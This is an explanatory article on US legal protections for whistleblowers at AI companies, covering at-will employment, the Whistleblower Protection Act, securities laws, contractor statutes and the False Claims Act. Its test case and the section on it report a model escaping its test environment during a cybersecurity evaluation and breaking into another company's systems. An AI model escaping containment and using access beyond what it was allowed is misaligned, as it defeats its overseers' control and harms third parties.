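# Legal protections for AI whistleblowers in the United States

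## What happens by default when an AI worker reports a danger?

An AI company in the United States may lawfully dismiss a worker for reporting a danger unless a specific protection applies. Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing people who report misconduct or danger at work, and no single federal law of this kind covers workers at AI companies. These workers rely on a mixture of federal statutes that Congress wrote for other industries, state laws of varying reach, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models (SB 53), some judge-made doctrines, and the companies' own policies.

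By early October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had fired three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Later that month twenty Democratic House members wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Whether any law protected them would depend on much the same facts the lawmakers asked about.

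### At-will employment

Employment is presumed to be at will in every state except Montana, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). Either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason, and the employer may also cut pay or benefits without notice. In Montana, an employer needs good cause to dismiss a worker who has completed a probationary period, as the MSU Extension Local Government Center explains in *What is The Montana Wrongful Discharge from Employment Act?* (2025). California, where many of the largest AI developers have their offices, follows the at-will rule. Section 2922 of its Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in *California Code, Labor Code*, lets either party end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other.

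A contract can override the rule, though American companies usually negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff. Courts have also made exceptions, the most widely accepted of which bars dismissals that violate a state's public policy. Legislatures have added many more, including statutes against discrimination and statutes against retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming a worker because of a report. A report is a protected disclosure if it meets a statute's conditions on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. An employer who punishes a worker for a protected disclosure breaks the law.

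So the worker has to find an exception that fits. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more than fifty federal statutes have whistleblower provisions, some of which cover private employers. But the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of Congress and their staff, notes in *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* that most of the statutes protecting private-sector workers apply to particular sectors, and that technology is not one of them. A technology worker has to rely on a law that Congress wrote to address something else, such as workplace safety or corporate fraud.

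### Free speech and the Whistleblower Protection Act

Two protections that a layperson might expect to help do not reach a private AI company.

The First Amendment's free-speech clause restrains government, so a private employer that fires someone for speaking does not violate it. The Supreme Court restated this principle in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Two film-makers had made a film critical of the private non-profit organisation that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels. The organisation aired the film but later suspended them from its services, and they sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no First Amendment claim. New York City had chosen the organisation to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily, but neither fact made it part of the government. A private body takes on the government's constitutional duties only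 in a few situations, such as when it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to the state alone. Several AI developers sell to federal agencies, but on the reasoning in *Halleck*, a government contract or licence does not by itself give a developer's staff free-speech rights against the developer.

The First Amendment gives even government employees only limited protection. When they speak as citizens on a matter of public concern, a court weighs their interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services. The amendment does not protect what they say as part of their official duties. A federal scientist whose job is to write about the dangers of AI models could therefore have no constitutional protection for her memos about them.

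The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would cover her, however, as it does most civil servants in the executive branch. *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, sets out its terms. The Act protects reports of any violation of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, and any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The employee may speak to anyone, including a newspaper, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. Her report can qualify whatever her motive, even if she made it off duty, did not put it in writing, or made it to the supervisor responsible for the problem.

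None of this extends to the private sector. The Act excludes employees of government contractors, whom Congress addressed in separate statutes, as well as the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. Most advanced AI models come from private companies, so the broadest federal whistleblower law does not cover the people who know those models best.

### Five questions to ask of any whistleblower law

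The remaining laws differ a great deal. Five questions help determine how useful one of them is to a particular worker.

1. Whom does it protect? Nearly always employees, often former employees and job applicants too. Interns, volunteers and contractors depend on the wording.
2. What may the worker report? Each statute names its categories of misconduct or danger, and a report outside them earns nothing.
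3. To whom may the worker report it? Some laws protect only reports to listed recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general (a watchdog within a government agency). Others also protect a word to a manager or to the public.
4. How does the worker prove the link between the report and the punishment? Under the Whistleblower Protection Act she must show, on the balance of probabilities, that her report was a contributing factor, which means that it played some part in the decision. Some other laws ask for more.
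5. What does the worker win? Usually some combination of the job back, lost pay and legal fees. One statute for the intelligence agencies forbids retaliation and gives the victim no way to seek relief.

A worker needs a good answer to all five questions. A law that covers her job and the subject of her report won't protect her if she told the wrong person or missed the deadline. According to the House Ombuds, deadlines range from thirty days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

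Some kinds of pressure fall outside nearly all of these laws. The same office cites investigations that an employer opens to discredit a whistleblower, defamation suits, and doxing (maliciously publishing someone's personal details).

### Reasonable belief, violations and dangers

Whistleblower laws usually protect a worker who reasonably believed what she reported, even if she was wrong. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists this standard among its *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*. For federal employees, the test is whether "a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts" could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Those facts include any the employee could readily have found out. An engineer who raises a false alarm keeps her protection if a sensible colleague with the same evidence might have raised it too. Her position is weaker if she could have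 settled the matter by quickly checking a log file but didn't.

A federal employee is also protected when she reports a violation that has not happened yet, so long as it is "real and immediate". She is not protected for reporting trivial violations or for voicing what the Congressional Research Service, following the courts, calls general philosophical or policy disagreements. An employee who says only "We are moving too fast" is probably not protected.

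Whistleblower laws differ in what the worker must believe, and for AI this difference matters more than any other. Many laws protect a report only if the worker reasonably believes that someone is breaking a law or regulation. She is protected even if that belief is mistaken, but generally not if she thinks the conduct is dangerous but lawful. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) notes that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create an obvious risk without breaking any law.

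Other laws have a danger standard, which protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public whether or not any law is broken. The model for this standard is the Whistleblower Protection Act. The board that hears federal employees' claims under the Act considers how likely the harm is and when it may occur in deciding whether a danger is specific, and the harm's consequences in deciding whether it is substantial.

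Commentators disagree about how well this test would work for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might safely run a project to build human-level AI, warns that the nature and timing of AI risks can be extremely hard to determine in advance, and that experts' estimates differ widely. If so, the requirement that the danger be specific could be hard to meet, because a worker could describe an enormous harm and still be unable to say how likely it is or when it might come. The paper mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, are less worried about the existing wording. They point out that the standard has been in federal law for decades and that courts have not read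 it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

Both may be right, but about different reports. A fear that AI will escape human control within the next decade fits the test poorly. A flaw that an engineer can reproduce fits it much better, although she would still have to explain what harm the flaw could cause.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* drew wide public attention to the complaint that the law focuses on violations when the worry is danger. TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had drawn criticism for exit agreements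 under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks that the public does not, have strong financial motives to avoid oversight, and owe governments little information and the public none. Until effective oversight exists, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that concern them are not yet regulated.

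The signatories addressed their requests to the companies, not to Congress. They wanted developers to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to stop using earned benefits such as shares as leverage against critics. They asked for an anonymous channel through which staff could reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns openly, in public if necessary, as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They agreed that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first.

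The letter's legal claim is hard to check because the signatories named no statute. Others have since made similar claims. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research finding that many protections, in the United States and abroad, centre on violations of law. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two whistleblower lawyers describe general state laws as useful when a worker reports conduct that breaks some other law.

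Still, the signatories' claim could be wrong for at least two reasons. First, some law that protects reports of danger may cover private AI workers after all. Sayidali and colleagues, who mostly share the signatories' view, name New York's as an exception among the states. Second, the claim may have become outdated, because every new rule for AI developers turns some dangers into violations, and California has passed such rules since June 2024. Whether the signatories were right, and whether they still are, depends on how each law applies to a particular person.

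### A test case

Suppose an engineer works for a privately held AI developer in San Francisco. While testing a new model, she discovers that it can escape its test environment, the sealed-off computers meant to contain it. She thinks the danger is serious, but she cannot find a law that the company is breaking.

In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation used a previously unknown software flaw to escape its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the House members' letter, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives had replied that testing must move fast for the models to ship on time. Once a model has entered another company's computers, a lawyer may well be able to identify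 a statute that was violated. That is hardest to do before such a break-in, when the engineer in San Francisco is reporting the danger and a warning is most useful.

If her employer dismisses her the next morning, the engineer has little protection by default. Her job has no fixed term, so California's at-will rule applies. The First Amendment does not bind the company. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover her either, though it would have covered a civil servant who found the same flaw while testing the model for a federal agency, at least if the civil servant held an ordinary post and the information was not secret. To challenge the dismissal, she needs an exception to the at-will rule from another source.

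Small changes in her situation could alter the answer. If she were a contractor, statutes that protect only employees would not cover her. If she worked from another state, she would come under that state's whistleblower law. If her company held federal contracts, the separate rules for such companies would apply. And if its shares traded on a stock exchange, she could ask whether it had misled investors about the danger she found.

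## When do federal securities laws protect AI workers?

Federal securities laws protect workers who report that a company has deceived its investors. The engineer in San Francisco could therefore use them to report a danger only if her discovery also suggests that her employer misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers reports to a manager, but mainly at companies that sell securities to the public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers workers at private companies, but only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale and trading of shares.

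### Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. According to the Supreme Court in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), employees of Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, faced retaliation, including dismissal, when they tried to report the misconduct. Enron's outside lawyers had advised its managers that the law generally allowed this. Section 806 of the Act, section 1514A of title 18 of the US Code, changed the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that handles these retaliation complaints, provides the section's full text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

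The section applies to any company that has registered a class of securities, such as its shares, under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file regular reports with the SEC under section 15(d) of that Act. It also applies to subsidiaries whose finances appear in the company's consolidated accounts, and it binds the company's officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents.

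The worker must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports is federal mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or that it breaks any SEC rule or any federal law on fraud against shareholders. Wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property, could in principle include lying to customers about a model's security to win a contract. However, courts have disagreed about whether the law protects workers who report such fraud when it has nothing to do with shareholders.

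A worker may report to a federal regulator or law-enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate or stop misconduct. The list does not include state officials or journalists, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeals court refused to protect employees who had gone to a newspaper.

A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days from the retaliation, or from the day she learned of it, to file a complaint with the Labor Department. OSHA investigates and issues an order. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge, then to the department's Administrative Review Board, and then to a federal court. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, and she has not delayed the decision in bad faith, she can start again in a federal district court, before a jury if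 she wishes.

The worker has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that she does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. If the worker succeeds, she can get her job back with her seniority intact, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract can waive these rights or force her to take the dispute to private arbitration instead of court.

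### Which AI developers are listed?

Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have been publicly traded for many years, and section 806 covers Google's AI researchers because Google is part of Alphabet's group. Two more AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its June offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November offering.

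OpenAI is still private, as are many smaller developers. OpenAI sent the SEC preliminary paperwork for an IPO in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, ABC News, 2026). In September, Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and put the listing off to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

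A company comes under section 806 when the SEC declares its registration statement effective, not when it announces a listing or sends the SEC a draft. The registration statement, which includes the prospectus, describes the company's business and risks to prospective investors. Once it is effective, section 15(d) requires the company to file reports. The section 12 registration that the company needs for trading on an exchange normally takes effect at the same time.

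Anthropic, for example, submitted a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June, before it had settled how many shares to sell or at what price (Anthropic 2026). When it set the price, the company announced that the SEC had declared the final statement effective on 18 November and that it expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic 2026). Under the wording of section 806, Anthropic's staff gained protection on 18 November. OpenAI's staff did not gain it when their company filed its own paperwork in June.

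Some other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley apply earlier than section 806 because they use the term "issuer", which section 806 does not. The Act defines "issuer" to include a company that has filed a registration statement that is not yet effective. A private company can also come under section 806 without listing, since it must register its shares under section 12 once it has enough shareholders. That count excludes most employees who received their shares as pay.

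A company writes its first prospectus in the months before the protection starts, which leaves a gap. Jonathan Zang, one of the two plaintiffs in *Lawson*, said that his employer had fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft registration statement. He could sue because the draft concerned mutual funds that already came under the Act. An employee who finds a falsehood in her own company's first prospectus has no claim under section 806 if the company dismisses her before the prospectus takes effect. She has a better argument if the company dismisses her afterwards, because the section restricts what a covered company may do to an employee, and its wording does not require that the company was already covered when she spoke.

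### Can staff of a private developer rely on its listed customers?

Private AI developers sell to many listed companies, and section 806 binds a listed company's contractors. The court in *Lawson* considered whether it also protects the contractors' own employees.

Zang and the other plaintiff, Jackie Lawson, worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but, like nearly all mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson, a senior finance director, said she had suffered retaliation after objecting to accounting methods that overstated the cost of running the funds. The firms replied that section 806 protects only a public company's own employees.

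The Court rejected this argument six to three. The section provides that no contractor may dismiss "an employee", which most naturally means the contractor's own employee, since contractors rarely have the power to dismiss anyone else's. Under the firms' reading, nobody who worked on the funds could safely have reported a fraud against the funds' investors. The outside accountants and lawyers whose part in the Enron fraud had prompted Congress to act could not safely have reported fraud either.

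But the justices did not settle how far this protection extends. The plaintiffs had suggested limiting contractors to people who perform a contract over a significant period, which would exclude passing sales. The federal government, supporting the plaintiffs, had proposed that the report must concern the contractor's work for the public company. The Court mentioned both limits as possible answers to the worry that the law would cover too many people, but left the boundary open because Congress plainly had reports of fraud on mutual-fund investors in mind.

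If lower courts adopt those limits, *Lawson* will help only a few people at private AI companies. Suppose a developer runs a system that values loans for a listed bank under a multiyear contract. One of its engineers finds that the system inflates the values and that both companies are hiding this from the bank's shareholders. Her position is close to Lawson's. The San Francisco engineer's position is much less similar. Her discovery concerns an unreleased model, and she has no evidence that any customer is deceiving its shareholders. If she suspects her employer of lying to its own investors, that suspected fraud is unrelated to its work as a contractor.

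A listed company's stake in the developer does not protect her either, unless the company includes the developer's finances in its consolidated accounts. Companies generally do this only for businesses they control.

### Dodd-Frank and the SEC

Dodd-Frank's rule against retaliation is more useful to people at private companies because it applies to any employer. It protects a "whistleblower", defined in the Act as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Those laws forbid fraud in private share sales as well as on the stock exchange. OpenAI, for example, was seeking up to $20 billion from investors in December 2026, according to EconoTimes. If an employee of a private developer believes the company is lying to investors in such a sale, she can report it to the SEC and Dodd-Frank will protect her.

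Dodd-Frank protects AI workers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. In its whistleblower rules, the SEC (2011) also extended protection to employees who had reported only inside their companies, but the Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers had worked for a real-estate investment company and accused a supervisor of illegally removing certain internal controls, as Courthouse News reported. He complained to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. He also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, which left Dodd-Frank as his remaining federal claim.

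All nine justices ruled against him. The Court said the programme's core objective was "to motivate people who know of securities law violations to tell the SEC" (quoted in Covington, *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss*, 2018). It noted that someone who tells both the SEC and her employer can still have a claim if the employer punishes her for the internal report. The SEC has since changed its rules to match the decision, and now requires a whistleblower to contact it in writing before the retaliation happens.

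The decision did less harm to employees of listed companies. They can still use Sarbanes-Oxley after reporting internally if they file in time, as the law firm Akin Gump points out in *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*. Employees of private companies usually have no Sarbanes-Oxley claim. Many conscientious employees would take a problem to their manager first, but under these two laws, that is riskier than reporting to the SEC for someone at OpenAI or a small start-up.

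Dodd-Frank is also more generous to those it covers. Under the U.S. Code's *Securities whistleblower incentives and protection*, a whistleblower can sue directly in federal court and may win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. She has six years from the retaliation to file, or three years from when she knew or should have known the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years.

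The Act offers money even to people who suffer no retaliation. If someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, the SEC must pay that person between 10 and 30 per cent of what the authorities collect. A separate SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact the agency, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements violated this rule.

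### How a safety problem can become investor fraud

Neither statute mentions AI safety, so a worker has to connect the danger to something the company told investors. Suppose a developer's annual report states that it tests every new model on computers with no internet connection. An engineer finds that her team connected those computers to the internet months ago to save time and that senior managers know. She can identify the false statement, use the network settings to prove it false, and explain why investors would care, since a model that broke into another company's systems could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. If the executives responsible for the annual report knew the truth, or recklessly ignored it, they may have committed securities fraud.

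A whistleblower does not have to prove fraud to be protected. Both laws require only that she sincerely and reasonably believe she is reporting a violation. An engineer who writes to her manager that the test computers are unsafe, but never mentions what the company told investors, will find it harder to show later that she was reporting fraud.

The closest precedents concern computer security. In 2024 a federal judge in New York let the SEC pursue a fraud claim against the software company SolarWinds over specific statements on its website about passwords and access controls. The judge dismissed claims over vaguer boasts about the company's commitment to security. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. Still, the ruling suggests that a specific false statement in a published safety policy might support a fraud claim even if the company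 never repeats it in an official filing, though a promise to "take safety seriously" probably would not.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet had told investors that security flaws could harm its business, but not that it had already found one in its social network, Google+. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this. By the same logic, a prospectus warning that models "may" escape their test environment could mislead investors if one already has. The two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. If OpenAI had reassured investors about its monitoring, the problems they described could make that reassurance false.

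The theory is much weaker when the worker and the company agree on the facts but disagree about the risk. Suppose executives write that they believe their safeguards are adequate, and the engineer thinks the executives are badly wrong. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis, such as that the company's own tests contradicted it. The engineer therefore has a stronger case if she reports the test results than if she argues that her judgement of the danger is better.

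The worker may also have trouble claiming protection if the company has never told investors anything about how it contains its models. A company has no general duty to tell investors everything they might like to know, and her discovery may not contradict anything it has said.

Investors may already know about the danger in general terms, because some developers discuss it openly. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, how he could invite Americans to invest while warning them that the technology could lead to their extinction. In *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, Stan (2026) reports that Moreno also quoted Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company and thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. After statements like these, an employee could hardly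 argue that the company had hidden the possibility of catastrophe from investors, but she could still report that it had lied about a particular test or safeguard.

Fraud and danger therefore do not always occur together. Some false statements that matter a great deal to investors, such as inflated sales figures, endanger nobody. A flaw that could hurt many people might have little effect on the share price, or the company might have been fully honest about it.

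### The test case before and after a listing

If the San Francisco engineer tells her manager only that the flaw she found is dangerous, securities law probably will not protect her, whether or not the company is listed. But suppose she also finds that the company assured investors in writing that its models cannot leave the test environment, after its managers had seen test results showing that they can. She now reasonably believes that the company has committed securities fraud. Which law protects her depends on whom she tells before the company dismisses her.

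| Whom she tells about the suspected fraud | Company still private | Company listed |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager only | Neither law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| A member of Congress only | Neither law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| The SEC, in writing | Dodd-Frank | Both laws |
| A journalist only | Neither law | Neither law |

In the middle column, a company preparing to list counts as "private" until the SEC declares its registration statement effective. An engineer at OpenAI would fall in that column in December 2026, while one at Anthropic would have left it on 18 November.

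If a private company dismisses an AI worker who has reported her concerns only to her manager, she can still write to the SEC. She might earn an award if the agency acts on her information. But the dismissal would not be unlawful under Dodd-Frank, because it happened before she wrote to the SEC.

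## Which government-contract and safety laws reach AI work?

If the San Francisco engineer's employer does business with the federal government, she may be protected for reporting a danger even when nobody has broken a law or misled an investor. Two statutes protect contractors' employees under the same danger standard that applies to civil servants. The other federal laws that might help her concern fraud against the government or safety in particular industries, and most of them require a violation.

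### Two statutes for contractors' employees

Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code covers companies that work for the Department of Defense or NASA. Section 4712 of title 41 covers contractors and grant recipients of other federal agencies. Congress created section 4712 in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016.

Both sections protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and organisations that receive federal grants. Under section 4712, as printed in the U.S. Code, an employee may report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, gross waste of federal funds, an abuse of authority or violation of law related to a contract, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this last category promising for AI but doubts whether workers could prove such a danger exists.

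The employee may report to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal spending for Congress), the federal official who oversees the contract, a law-enforcement agency, or a court. Inside the company, she must tell someone whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A compliance officer qualifies, but the leader of her research team might not. Neither section protects a report to a journalist.

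An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, doesn't allege anything the section forbids, or repeats a case she has already brought elsewhere. The inspector general has 180 days to report, or up to 360 if the employee agrees to an extension. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her, compensate her and pay her legal costs. If the agency head denies relief, or has issued no order 210 days after the employee complained, she can usually sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. As under the Whistleblower Protection Act, she needs to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation.

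Even an AI company with close ties to an agency may not retaliate against an employee because a federal official asked it to, unless the official had the authority to give a binding order and gave one. An employment agreement cannot waive the employee's rights. The Department of Defense's *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees* adds that the department may not award contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to its investigators, though that rule does not mention reports of danger.

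### Intelligence work

Neither section applies to the intelligence agencies. Employees of a company that works for one of them also lose protection for any report that concerns the agency's activities or is based on something they discovered while working for it. An engineer who finds a flaw while adapting a model for the National Security Agency (NSA) cannot use section 4701. A colleague at the same company who finds the flaw in ordinary research probably can, if the company also holds a regular defence contract.

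The first engineer has a weaker substitute in section 3234 of title 50, which bars intelligence contractors from punishing employees for lawful reports to certain officials and to the congressional intelligence committees. This statute also has a danger standard, but it leaves enforcement to the President, so an employee who loses her job cannot sue the company under it.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use its services without a new agreement. That should keep most OpenAI staff outside the exclusion. The boundary may be harder to draw elsewhere, because the armed services have their own intelligence branches, which also count as intelligence agencies.

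Neither section gives an employee a new right to disclose classified information, so she would have to report it through a channel that the secrecy rules already allow.

### How close must the link to the contract be?

Developers of general-purpose AI models now do a lot of defence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection to put AI on its classified networks, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

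Suppose an engineer at one of these companies has never worked on the defence agreement, and she reports a danger in a model the company is developing for everyone. Section 4701 does not require her to work on the contract, because it protects "an employee of a contractor", and the U.S. Code defines a contractor as "a person awarded a contract with an agency".

That definition could still exclude her if a company other than her employer signed the contract. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and Google also sells to the government through a separate unit. A researcher employed by the parent company would have to argue that the parent is a subcontractor because it supplies the model.

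The danger she reports probably need not concern the contract either. Section 4701 ties mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law to a defence contract, but it lists danger to the public in a separate paragraph that does not mention contracts. Congress apparently chose not to require a link there. A company could reply that the whole section is about contracting, and that the Pentagon's complaint rules require the employee to identify the contract and the "violation of law, rule, or regulation giving rise to the disclosure". The second requirement fits a report of danger badly, since there may be no violation to name, and a regulation cannot remove protection that the statute grants. Still, an employee would be wise to explain how the danger affects the government's work.

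This may not be difficult for a general-purpose model. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal in August 2026. A flaw in the model behind one of these products could affect military users as well as the public. The 2025 agreements also mention future models. The Intercept quotes a passage in which the Pentagon expects AI companies to help it understand "the risks that might be associated with subsequent near-term frontier AI models".

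The link is weaker if the military uses a different version. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a contract document requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final agreement includes this wording. If such a version existed, tests of the public model might reveal little about how the military's model behaves.

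A more serious doubt is that Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants but does not mention "other transactions", agreements that let an agency pay for research and prototypes without following most procurement rules. The Pentagon described OpenAI's 2025 award as an other transaction. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that much of the reporting suggests the Pentagon's other AI deals take the same form.

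The company could cite the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), which distinguishes other transaction agreements from standard procurement contracts and grants. It could also argue that Congress expressly applied the procurement ethics rules to prototype agreements and could have done the same with whistleblower protection. The employee could answer that the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* calls these agreements "legally binding contracts". An earlier Department of Defense guide (2017) describes them as exempt from laws that apply only to procurement contracts, but not generally from laws that apply regardless of the type of agreement. Section 4701 says "contract", not "procurement contract", so the employee's reading seems slightly better, but risking a career on it would be dangerous.

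She would be safer if the company also held an ordinary federal contract, or if the agreement itself provided whistleblower protection. The Pentagon's rules require a clause on whistleblower rights in all its contracts, including those for commercial products. An inspector general's audit of fiscal year 2020 contracts found that officials generally included the clause, according to the Department of Defense's *Whistleblower Protections in Defense Contracts*.

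Protection can also end when a developer loses its government business. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off the company's models. Once a developer has no federal contract, subcontract or grant, it is no longer a "contractor", and an employee it then dismisses will struggle to use either section.

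### Fraud against the government

The False Claims Act covers other transactions because it applies to requests for federal money "under a contract or otherwise". It forbids companies from submitting false claims for payment or using false statements that are material to such claims, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Qui Tam*. Private citizens may sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money recovered.

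The Act's rule against retaliation, section 3730(h) of title 31 of the U.S. Code, protects any "employee, contractor, or agent" who takes lawful steps to bring such a suit or to stop a violation. Congress added contractors and agents after two federal appeals courts refused to protect independent contractors, according to legislative history reproduced in Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act Whistleblower Protection*. The change helps freelance specialists whom AI developers hire to attack their models to find weaknesses, because sections 4701 and 4712 protect only employees.

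In *O'Hara v. Nika Technologies* (2017), quoted in Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act and NDAA Whistleblower Protection FAQs*, a federal appeals court held that the Act can protect someone who exposes fraud by a company other than their employer. An employee of an outside testing firm could therefore be protected for reporting a developer. *Former Whistleblowers*, a law-review article, explains that courts disagree about whether the Act covers retaliation against people who have already left their jobs. In some parts of the country, a company that blacklists a former worker may not violate the Act.

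According to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §3730*, a worker has three years to sue and, if she wins, can get her job back and receive twice her lost pay with interest, plus compensation for other losses and legal fees.

Suppose a developer must keep its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on computers that meet a federal security standard. It certifies each quarter that it does, and the Pentagon pays on that basis. An engineer discovers that hundreds of staff can copy the weights to their laptops and that the managers who sign the certificates know it. She tells the compliance office that the certificates are false and asks the company to stop billing until it fixes the problem. If the company fires her for this, she has a strong claim, even if nobody has stolen the weights.

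In a similar real case in 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses while falsely claiming that the software met security standards. A former employee had brought the suit. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Illumina did not admit liability.

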